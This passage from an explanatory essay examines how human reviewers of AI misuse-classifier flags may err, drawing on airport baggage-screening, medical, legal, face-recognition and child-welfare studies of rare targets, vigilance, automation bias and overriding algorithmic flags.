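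A more disputed explanation is that people press the wrong button. After hundreds of harmless images, they may press "clear" before they have finished looking. In one early experiment, the prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but Peltier and Becker report that they and others failed to replicate this. Chen and Howe conclude that such slips explain some misses in easy searches but not in difficult ones, where people still miss rare targets even when they can correct themselves.

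Targets are less rare at real checkpoints than in a laboratory search at 1% prevalence. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners often find other prohibited items, such as liquids, and that airports insert fake threats into a small share of images. But finding liquids may not help screeners much in finding bombs. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of the images and a gun in 1%. The frequent bottles did not reduce the miss rate for guns. People found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, so frequent targets apparently help only when they belong to the same category as the rare ones.

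### How long a screener can keep going

European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which a screener takes a ten-minute break or does another job at the checkpoint. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) cites an airport security expert for the view that the limit probably comes from vigilance research on other tasks. Performance in those tasks often falls within the first 15 to 30 minutes. The rule has become inconvenient as airports move screeners to quiet rooms away from the checkpoint, because every rotation now requires a walk.

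Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 71 professional screeners on simulated cabin bags in two one-hour sessions. One group took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Half the images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Sensitivity, measured by d_a, did not fall over the hour in either group, and rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to detection, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

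The false alarm rate did change with time. Between the first and second 20 minutes, it rose when threats were common and fell when they were rare, then levelled off in both conditions. The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently had to experience this before they fully adjusted. If the experiment had included only the condition with rare threats, a reader could easily have mistaken this adjustment for fatigue.

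The pattern of errors helps to tell the effects apart.

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets become rare | Fall | Fall | Shorter |
| Long session on a classic vigilance task | Fall | Rise | Longer |
| Long session of X-ray screening, with rare threats | Steady or falling | Fall | Shorter |

People on a classic vigilance task become worse at telling targets from everything else. Screeners on a long session seem instead to save effort by deciding faster and sending fewer bags for a search. An earlier laboratory study that Buser summarises found the same pattern in screeners over four hours. Hits and false alarms both fell after the first hour, but sensitivity did not measurably decline.

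Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where a missed threat could have real consequences. They allowed 22 screeners to work for up to 60 minutes in a room near the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The analysis of long sessions covered about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 with fake threats. The hit rate held steady over time when the workload was low or average, as it was for 85% of the images. The hit rate fell as the session went on when screeners processed many images a minute.

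Differences between screeners also explained more of the variation in hits (9.9%) than session time, workload, time of day and date combined (1.8%).

An Australian field study by Meuter and Lacherez had also found a decline in sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser's thesis gives two accounts of the size of this decline. One paper in the thesis puts the fall in the hit rate at about two percentage points, while another describes a drop from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. A strict time limit might be justified if the fall was seven points, but hardly if it was two. Neither field study could measure false alarms properly, so the screeners may have become less able to recognise threats or merely less willing to report them.

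These studies give little support for a fixed 20-minute limit at every workload. They also provide only limited evidence that screeners can work for a full hour. Threats were far more common in the laboratory than at an airport. In the field, screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the longest sessions probably came from people who still felt alert. The average field session lasted only 35 minutes. Screeners said continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes. Buser's suggestion of 30 to 40 minutes, ideally with some choice for the screener, fits the results better than 20 or 60. A limit on images per minute might protect detection more than a limit on minutes, although neither field study tested one.

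### Attempts to reduce misses

One remedy for rare targets is to add more of them. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained targets, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained targets. During the bursts, people learned whether they had been right. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts improved sensitivity too. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts, which added 40% to the number of bags in the first experiment.

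In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets out by mixing 50 displays that always contained a target into 250 ordinary ones. They showed students the answer after each of the 50. This raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays as much as a single block of frequent targets did, with hardly any false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that the extra targets drew people's attention to similar shapes without making them search more thoroughly.

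Chen and Howe compared adding targets with double reading, in which two people examine every image. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe had students search for simulated tumours, present in 4% of images, under a similar system. They then gave each image to only one first reader and used the time saved for catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

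When the tumours were hard to distinguish from the background, the hit rate probably rose with catch trials, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. An earlier experiment with letters, which were easier to distinguish, gave weak evidence of a real improvement. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with 14 first readers in each, and none of the students had medical training, so the results are better evidence against a large gain than against any gain.

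These results also do not show that double reading solves the problem. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, and Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Rarity seems to make both readers prone to the same mistake.

Several attempts to make people search more carefully have failed. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them half of the display at a time solved the problem. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss lie in areas they never looked at, but that showing searchers where they had looked did not help. Breaks have not been shown to help with rare targets either, and in Buser's experiment they made no difference at either prevalence.

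Training may help more. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) taught one group of novices to recognise harmless objects and another to recognise threats. The first group was better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, even when most of the harmless objects were new to them (d′ of 1.34 against 0.81). Half of the test bags contained a threat, so the experiment doesn't show whether this advantage would hold when threats are rare. It suggests that reviewers benefit from knowing what ordinary items look like.

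### Prevalence in a queue of flags

The prevalence that matters to a reviewer of AI use is the share of dangerous cases among those the reviewer sees. If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, that share equals the classifier's PPV. In the earlier example of a million requests, about one flag in 57 was correct, so the reviewer would be working close to the 1% prevalence at which misses quadrupled in the laboratory. If half the flags were correct, the problem would largely disappear.

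The experiments above used letters, X-ray images and simulated tumours. None asked people to moderate content, spot phishing emails or read text for signs of misuse, so applying their results to AI review is an inference. The shift in criterion seems most likely to carry over, because it is a change in how much evidence people demand and could affect any repeated yes-or-no decision. Early quitting might mean skimming a long conversation and stopping before the harmful part. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because a reader follows a text in order and can judge it by its meaning, while a screener searches a jumble of overlapping objects.

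If the effect does carry over, a more sensitive classifier could lead reviewers to catch fewer dangerous requests. Suppose, as before, that a loose setting flags 90 of 100 dangerous requests and a strict one flags 71, with PPVs of 1.8% and about 12%. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags in the strict queue, they catch 64 dangerous requests. To match that with the loose setting, they would have to uphold at least 71% of its correct flags. They might manage this, but the loose queue is about nine times as long. Unless the company hires more reviewers, each will have to work faster, and in both airport field studies long sessions did the most harm when screeners were working fast.

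Reviewers may also misjudge how rare dangerous cases are when most of the flags in their queue are false alarms. They seldom find out that a case they cleared was dangerous, so they probably judge prevalence by the flags they uphold. Every miss then makes dangerous cases seem rarer than they are, which could make the next miss more likely. Telling reviewers the true PPV should help a little, but in Buser's experiment the screeners' criterion kept shifting with experience even though they knew the prevalence.

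The cost formula gives a rough test of when a reviewer should clear a flag from such a queue. At a PPV of 1.8%, there are about 56 false flags for every correct one. If missing an attack is more than 56 times as bad as an unnecessary further check, a reviewer who has learned nothing beyond the flag should order the check, and should clear the flag only with some evidence that the request is harmless. The answer changes if upholding a flag means closing the user's account, because a false alarm then harms the user much more.

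When most flags are correct, reviewers face the opposite risk. At fal, an early user of the abuse-image classifier that OpenAI offered to vetted organisations in November 2026, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags. Reviewers who see mostly real abuse may come to expect it, as the searchers at 98% prevalence seem to have done, and uphold flags on innocent images too readily. Some of the 72% could be such mistakes, since the figure comes from the reviewers' own decisions.

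The overall PPV can also obscure how rarely reviewers see a particular kind of misuse. Suppose 500 of 1,000 flags are correct, 499 of them for cyberattacks and one for a biological weapon. Overall prevalence is 50%, but the prevalence of biological weapons is 0.1%, about as rare as the items that players of Airport Scanner usually missed. The results for guns and water bottles, and for Ts and Os, suggest that finding many cyberattacks would not keep a reviewer alert to biological weapons. A company could send biology flags to separate reviewers, which would raise the prevalence of biological misuse in their queue and let them learn what ordinary biology requests look like.

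Companies could also add catch trials to the queue by inserting requests already known to be harmful and telling reviewers afterwards whether they were right. To help with rare kinds of misuse, the trials would have to include examples of each kind. They might also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms, because harmless requests that a classifier has flagged tend to resemble harmful ones, much as the background resembled the tumours in Chen and Howe's harder experiment. The extra false alarms may be acceptable where a reviewer's suspicion leads only to a closer look, but they outweigh the benefit of the trials where it leads directly to a ban.

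A second model that assesses each request separately avoids some of these problems. It does not tire, and a thousand harmless requests in a row cannot change its criterion if it has no record of them. But its criterion still depends on the mix of examples in its training and on the threshold its developers choose, so it can be set too high to flag some rare misuse from the start.

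## Automation bias and misdirected attention

A flag influences where a reviewer looks and what the reviewer expects to find. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's verdict more weight than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong flag, for example by suspending a vaccine researcher whom the classifier took for a threat. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something the machine did not flag, as when a baggage screener glances at a bag the software has not marked and overlooks the knife in it.

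Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias. Reliance, which means relaxing when the machine raises no alarm, is sensible if the machine seldom misses anything. It becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the machine's miss rate justifies. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a classifier is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. To detect that bias, an experimenter has to compare people's decisions with and without the machine on cases where the machine is wrong.

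### Whether false alarms and misses do separate harm

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance, which is acting on a machine's alarms, and reliance, which is trusting the machine when it is silent. The distinction suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance, making people slower to act on alarms, and that misses should reduce reliance, making people watch more closely when there is no alarm. An ideal operator would judge the machine's alarms and its silence separately, because a machine that often raises false alarms may still be trustworthy when it is silent.

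In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep the two separate. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. One group worked without help. The others had an aid that announced failures aloud, and the experimenters told them what kind of error to expect from it. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials.

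| Aid | d′ for detecting failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Missed 32 of the 40 failures | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

As the theory predicts, students whose aid missed most failures responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid but followed the moving target less accurately, presumably because they kept checking the gauge themselves. False alarms had a wider effect than the theory predicts. They slowed responses to true alarms and also worsened tracking while the aid was silent, even though the aid that gave them never missed a failure. Earlier experiments with simulated drone flights had suggested the same, but their statistical evidence was weak.

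Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alarms may be disruptive. False alarms may also damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* likewise lists the obviousness of a machine's errors among the things that change how much people depend on it. Or students may check the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. The design makes this last explanation more plausible, because the aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, which gave students good reason to watch the gauge even if they trusted the aid's silence.

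The experiment is therefore good evidence against complete independence, but weaker evidence that false alarms make people trust an aid less when it is silent. It also had only about eight students in each group. Each faulty aid made only one kind of error, while a real classifier makes both.

Whichever explanation is right, it matters for AI review that students with the aid that raised false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They were slow to believe its true alarms, yet they agreed with 35% of its false ones. An unreliable aid can evidently produce both the cry-wolf effect and errors of commission in the same people.

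### Alarms that point to the wrong place

An alarm can also point to the wrong place. Explosives-detection software may draw a box around a harmless block of cheese in a bag that has a knife in its side pocket. Researchers call this a miscue. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied how miscues affect professional airport screeners. The results come from 99 screeners, after exclusions. Huegli also led the 2020 experiment on compliance (published under the spelling Hügli).

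Each screener judged 534 realistic colour X-ray images, with 15 seconds for each. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and another 32 a knife. Simulated software framed 48 of the 64 bombs correctly. It also raised 32 wrong alarms, and the three groups of screeners differed only in where these alarms appeared.

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife |
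|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in both groups with miscues found about eight percentage points fewer of the knives than those who had only false alarms. Only the group with both kinds of error did clearly worse on guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs and rated their trust in the software about equally, at roughly 3 on a scale of 1 to 7.

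The eight-point difference probably understates the effect of a single miscue, because half of the bags with knives in the miscues-only group had no alarm. If the whole difference came from the other half, screeners were about 16 points less likely to find a knife when the software drew a frame around something else in the bag.

The screeners correctly recognised most miscues as wrong alarms, since the framed object was not an explosive, but some of them then missed the knife. In the miscues-only group, every bag with an alarm contained something prohibited, so a screener who sent all of these bags to secondary search would have let none of those knives through. The screeners could not know this, because the experimenters had told them that miscues were possible but not how common they were.

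Huegli and colleagues suggest that people may stop searching once they have dealt with the framed object. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the screeners did not decide faster, but they may have spent time on the frame that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag. Eye tracking could test this. The group that saw both kinds of error did at least as badly as the miscues-only group, although it saw half as many miscues. Perhaps the screeners who saw only miscues learned to look for something else when an alarm was wrong, while those who also saw ordinary false alarms could not learn this.

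The experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it. At a real checkpoint, a screener who upheld a miscue would have sent the bag to secondary search, where an officer might have found the knife anyway. Some of the misses would therefore have been harmless, but not many, since screeners rejected most miscues. Other features of the experiment probably made the effect look smaller than it would be at work. Prohibited items were in 24% of the images, and Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more damage when threats are rare. They also cite an earlier experiment in which students searching black-and-white images for knives missed most of them when the aid pointed elsewhere.

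### What expertise changes

Experience might protect screeners from an automated aid's errors, or it might make them trust a familiar aid too much. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never done the job. Both groups searched greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to frame the suspicious object or the whole bag, or switch off. The aid never missed a target, but it was only 75% reliable because it sometimes raised an alarm on a harmless bag or framed the wrong object.

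| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Targets located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

An automated aid can change experts' decisions without making them much better at the task. The aid made students better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones but made almost no difference to the screeners' sensitivity. Instead, it shifted the screeners' criterion, so they called more bags dangerous. Calculated from the reported averages, their hit rate rose from about 76% to 84% and their false alarm rate from about 6% to 9%.

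Screeners followed more of the alarms than students did, but they did not report significantly more trust in the aid. Students who trusted the aid more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.56. Among screeners the correlation was close to zero, although it was based on only 12 of them. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their decisions, while students used it to decide.

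The screeners may have complied more because they were more skilled, rather than because they deferred more. Without the aid, screeners found about 76% of the targets and students about 48%. If both groups had ignored the aid completely, the screeners would still have agreed with many more of its true alarms. Skill alone could explain most of the 18-point gap in compliance. An AI company would face the same problem if it ranked its reviewers by how often they agreed with the classifier, since the best reviewers and the most credulous ones could both rank near the top.

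### Why reviewers ignore some alarms and follow others

In the 2020 experiment, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which are very hard to recognise. Students in the 2019 experiment also had a hard task, but they relied on the machine. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine which way people err. It may matter more whether they notice the difficulty. A screener who sees what looks like food inside the frame believes the check has succeeded. The students knew they could not read X-ray images well, and rated their confidence at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the screeners.

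*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) found a similar role for confidence among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

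Experts who had more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. But experts who were more confident in the second round, when they had the AI's help, relied on it more. A plausible reason is that agreeing with a machine makes people feel surer. If so, reviewers' stated confidence after seeing a flag is a poor test of whether they have checked it.

The experts also judged half of the images under time pressure, which led them to give the AI's estimate more weight. It made the errors caused by wrong AI estimates larger, but not more frequent. Time pressure may affect a reviewer with a long queue in the same way.

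Showing people the reason for an alarm can help them dismiss a false alarm or mislead them into accepting it. A frame around an obvious piece of cheese is easy to dismiss, but a wrong reason that sounds right is much harder to reject. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) showed this with people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network, where the AI sometimes suggested the wrong section of German criminal law. Wrong suggestions misled people most often when they were close to the truth, such as incitement in place of hate speech, and least often when they were legally irrelevant.

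A reviewer at an AI company could thus make both mistakes on one shift. After a hundred false flags on ordinary virology questions, the reviewer dismisses the next one at a glance. The reviewer then gets a flag on a technical exchange about protein design, can't judge the science, and upholds the flag without really checking it because the label "biology" fits.

### What a reviewer should see, and when

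A review screen might show the classifier's category, its score, a written explanation or the passage that triggered the flag. Experiments on related tasks suggest this choice matters a good deal, although none of those described here tested professional reviewers of flagged AI conversations.

Sekwenz and colleagues tested the effect of displaying a category most directly. They analysed answers from 450 people in Germany, 150 for each of three versions of a reporting form. The first version had no AI help, the second highlighted a single legal category with a short rationale, and the third gave arguments for and against several categories. Each participant with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

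| AI help | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One category with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The small difference in the middle column could be due to chance, while the large one on the right almost certainly is not. The figures also show roughly when each form is better. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the expected accuracy is

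one category: 0.867(1 − e) + 0.46e

arguments for several: 0.82(1 − e) + 0.74e

People do equally well with the arguments and with a single category when the AI is wrong about 14% of the time, and better with the arguments when it is wrong more often. A wrong legal category is not quite the same as a false flag, but a queue in which most flags are false is far above that error rate. The arguments did slow people down. When the advice was correct, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with a single category.

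Scores and explanations have similar risks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at Google DeepMind had people check AI-written sentences with help from a second AI that searched the web. The second AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. When the team showed people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation for these harder sentences, they relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

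Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, better than people or the AI alone, when the AI classified the easier sentences and people judged the harder ones with this evidence. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. A display that suits new reviewers may need to change as they gain experience.

A longer explanation is not a reliable remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern that people "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. The evidence is mixed, since *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that written AI analyses did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance when people predicted incomes and repeat offending.

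Seeing an AI's verdict can also make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements. Half saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the case files, and they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than the rest. They accepted some wrong recommendations that students without AI would have avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The recommendations helped because the AI was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, and because students could check a quoted date or balance faster than they could find it. A misuse classifier lacks both advantages if most of its flags are false and its screen shows only a category and a score.

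*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a milder form of help, in which people saw the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper interprets this difference as over-reliance. But accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, so the figures show only that bad advice helped people less, not that it harmed them.

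Another option is to hide the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports that people's estimates shifted more towards a number when they saw it before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. These were general estimates and involved no AI verdict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied a closer case, time-critical medical decisions in which recommendations appeared after a delay. Of 34 wrong answers in cases with a wrong recommendation, 26 came before the recommendation appeared. Only two people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six gave a wrong first answer after seeing the recommendation. People who answer early may be more confident, so the delay may not fully explain these results.

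Hiding the classifier's verdict also keeps the reviewer's judgment independent. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted them so readily that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models then appeared more accurate when graded against these labels. Similarly, a company that estimates its classifier's PPV from reviewers who have seen the verdict will probably overestimate it.

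### A biology flag on a fraudulent conversation

Suppose a user asks an AI model how a respiratory virus enters human cells. The user then asks for a leaflet about a nasal spray that supposedly blocks the virus, ten testimonials from invented patients, and a letter from an invented university laboratory confirming that the spray works. The classifier flags the first question, and the reviewer's screen highlights it and shows the category "biology" and a score of 0.9.

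The reviewer correctly judges that the biology question is textbook material and clears the flag. But the testimonials and the letter are signs of fraud, and nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The reviewer misses them, just as the screener who correctly dismissed the framed cheese missed the knife.

The reviewer might instead find the user vaguely suspicious and uphold the flag. At an airport, this would probably be fine, because an officer who opens a bag for the wrong reason can still find the knife. An AI company might send the case to a biosecurity specialist, who would also check it for biological misuse and clear it. If nobody looks again, the company will record a correct biology flag and no fraud.

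None of the usual displays solves this problem. The score concerns only biology, and a written explanation of why viral entry can be dangerous would make the reviewer think harder about the virus. The highlighted passage is the most useful display for checking the flag, but it is also the most similar to the red frame around the cheese. The good results with quotations came from tasks with a fixed question, such as whether a sentence was true or a debt case met a legal requirement. Those results support showing a reviewer the evidence for a flag, but they don't show that the reviewer will still notice a different kind of harm.

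The company could ask the reviewer two separate questions: whether the flag is right, and whether anything else in the conversation breaks the rules. The reviewer would answer the second question first, before seeing the category and the highlighting, with a short list of the kinds of misuse to look for. Worledge and colleagues think a checklist like this may have helped even their unaided students, who rejected more of the defective cases than the court had. But someone would have to read the whole conversation, which is hard to justify for every flag in a queue of thousands. It would take less work to run a fraud classifier over every conversation that has a biology flag and show the reviewer both results, though this works only for kinds of misuse that the company already has a classifier for.

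A company could also use the miscue experiment to test whether false flags distract its reviewers. It could insert signs of fraud into test conversations, put a false biology flag on half of them and no flag on the rest, and compare how often reviewers find the fraud. If they find it less often in the flagged half, the flag is drawing their attention away.

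## What a reviewer must know to clear a flag correctly

A classifier flags a question about growing a virus, and a reviewer clears the flag because the user works at a vaccine laboratory. The argument for this contextual override has four premises:

1. The classifier lacks a fact that bears on whether the request is dangerous.
2. The reviewer has that fact.
3. The fact is reliable.
4. The reviewer gives it the right weight.

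If all four hold, the reviewer can improve on the classifier's decision even if the classifier is generally the better judge of text. The argument fails if any of them is false. For example, the reviewer may know nothing beyond the flagged conversation, or the user may have invented the laboratory. Even if the laboratory is real, the reviewer may give it too much weight, since people who work with dangerous viruses are better able than most to misuse them.

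### The decision rule

The earlier formula for weighing misses against false alarms also tells a reviewer when to clear a flag. Let q be the probability that the flag is correct, given everything the reviewer knows. Clearing it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss, and upholding it (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm, so the reviewer should clear the flag when

[q / (1 − q)] × [cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm] < 1

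The first bracket holds the odds that the flag is correct. The second holds the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. In the earlier queue of 90 correct and 5,000 false flags, the odds are 0.018 before the reviewer learns anything more. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the product is 18 and the reviewer should uphold the flag. A fact about the user would justify clearing the flag only if it were more than 18 times as common among people with false flags as among people with correct ones.

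The same reasoning shows whether a reviewer does more good than harm over a whole queue. The table compares three reviewers against a policy of upholding every flag, on the assumption that each flag belongs to a different user.

| Reviewer | Harmless users freed | Dangerous requests released | Cost ratio above which the reviewer does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears 98% of false flags and 5% of correct ones | 4,900 | 4.5 | 1,089 |
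| Clears 98% of false flags and 50% of correct ones | 4,900 | 45 | 109 |
| Clears 98% of all flags at random | 4,900 | 88 | 56 |

The first reviewer spares 4,900 users a false alarm but releases 4.5 dangerous requests, which is worthwhile as long as one miss is less bad than 4,900 / 4.5, or about 1,089, false alarms. The second reviewer releases ten times as many dangerous requests, so the limit drops to about 109. If a miss is between 109 and 1,089 times as bad as a false alarm, the first reviewer improves the outcome and the second makes it worse. Yet the first decides 97.9% of flags correctly and the second 97.2%, so a manager who counted correct decisions could hardly tell them apart.

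Nobody knows how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm in AI misuse, and the ratio must vary a great deal. When a false alarm triggers a fallback, the user gets a somewhat worse answer. Most misses probably do no harm, because an attacker still needs materials, skill and luck, but a few could be disastrous. Suppose that one miss in a million leads to a disaster a billion times as bad as a false alarm. The average miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the first reviewer is only just worth having. If one miss in 100,000 leads to such a disaster, the ratio is 10,000. A reviewer who cleared 98% of the false flags would then be worth having only if they released no more than about one in 180 of the dangerous requests.

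These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer needs much better evidence to clear a biology flag than, say, a spam flag. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it accepted so many false alarms because a catastrophe was possible.

### Reviewing the same evidence as the machine

A reviewer who reads only the flagged text has no outside facts to add, so they can help only by interpreting the text better than the classifier did. Face recognition is a good test of how much this can help. The software scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. When it matches two different people, a reviewer may catch the mistake by looking at the same photographs.

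Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces. In three pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. The other nine showed different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at various thresholds. The algorithm wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of different people at the loosest threshold and about one in 100,000 at the strictest.

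The volunteers failed to catch 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter threshold removes the easy mistakes, and the pairs that remain are people who look alike to humans too. (The paper also says that detection fell by more than half, but its data show a fall from about 91% to 79%. It was the misses that more than doubled.)

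The stricter threshold is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who performed as these volunteers did would miss roughly 90 of them. The strictest setting would produce ten, and they would miss about two. The study therefore gives no reason to loosen a threshold to make reviewers' work easier, but it does show that reviewers contribute less per case as the machine improves, when they have only the machine's evidence.

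The volunteers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person. When a match is a warning, as on a police watch list, rejecting it means clearing a flag. At the strictest setting, the volunteers would have cleared 79% of the false warnings and 33% of the correct ones. In the queue of 5,090 flags, a reviewer with those rates would free 3,950 wrongly flagged users and release about 30 dangerous requests. That would do more harm than good if releasing one dangerous request were more than 133 times as harmful as leaving one user wrongly blocked.

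Trained reviewers would probably do better. The experimenters chose the hardest pairs at each setting, and volunteers may have leaned towards answering "different" because they saw three times as many mismatched pairs as matching ones. But the photographs were all high quality, and the volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict, which might have swayed them.

The volunteers' d′ also depended on the algorithm. At the strictest setting, it ranged from 1.06 on one algorithm's mistakes to 1.44 on another's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's errors, and the same advice could apply to misuse classifiers. If two classifiers have equal hit and false alarm rates, the one whose false flags people can recognise more easily is better for human review.

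Anthropic's August retraining of Fable's biology classifier removed many of the easy false flags, so the remaining ones probably look more like dangerous requests. If so, reviewers will find them harder to clear correctly from the text alone and will depend more on facts from outside the conversation.

### Who gained by overriding

Child welfare, hiring and bail are closer tests of contextual override, because the people making these decisions knew things that the algorithm did not.

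In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, a technical fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

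The workers corrected many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They were much less successful with scores that were too high. They cleared without investigation 43% of the cases marked "mandatory" by mistake, but also 34% of all cases marked "mandatory", so a clearance was only weak evidence that the flag was wrong.

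However, flags were judged "wrong" by the corrected score, not by what later happened to the child. A worker could have been right to clear a correctly calculated flag if the caller's account showed that the child was safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original evidence helped the workers most. The workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which showed a family's history even when the tool had wrongly counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff may lack that skill. In a follow-up also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and found a slight automation bias in cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close. They also caution that the fault did not affect cases at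 random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways that the workers noticed.

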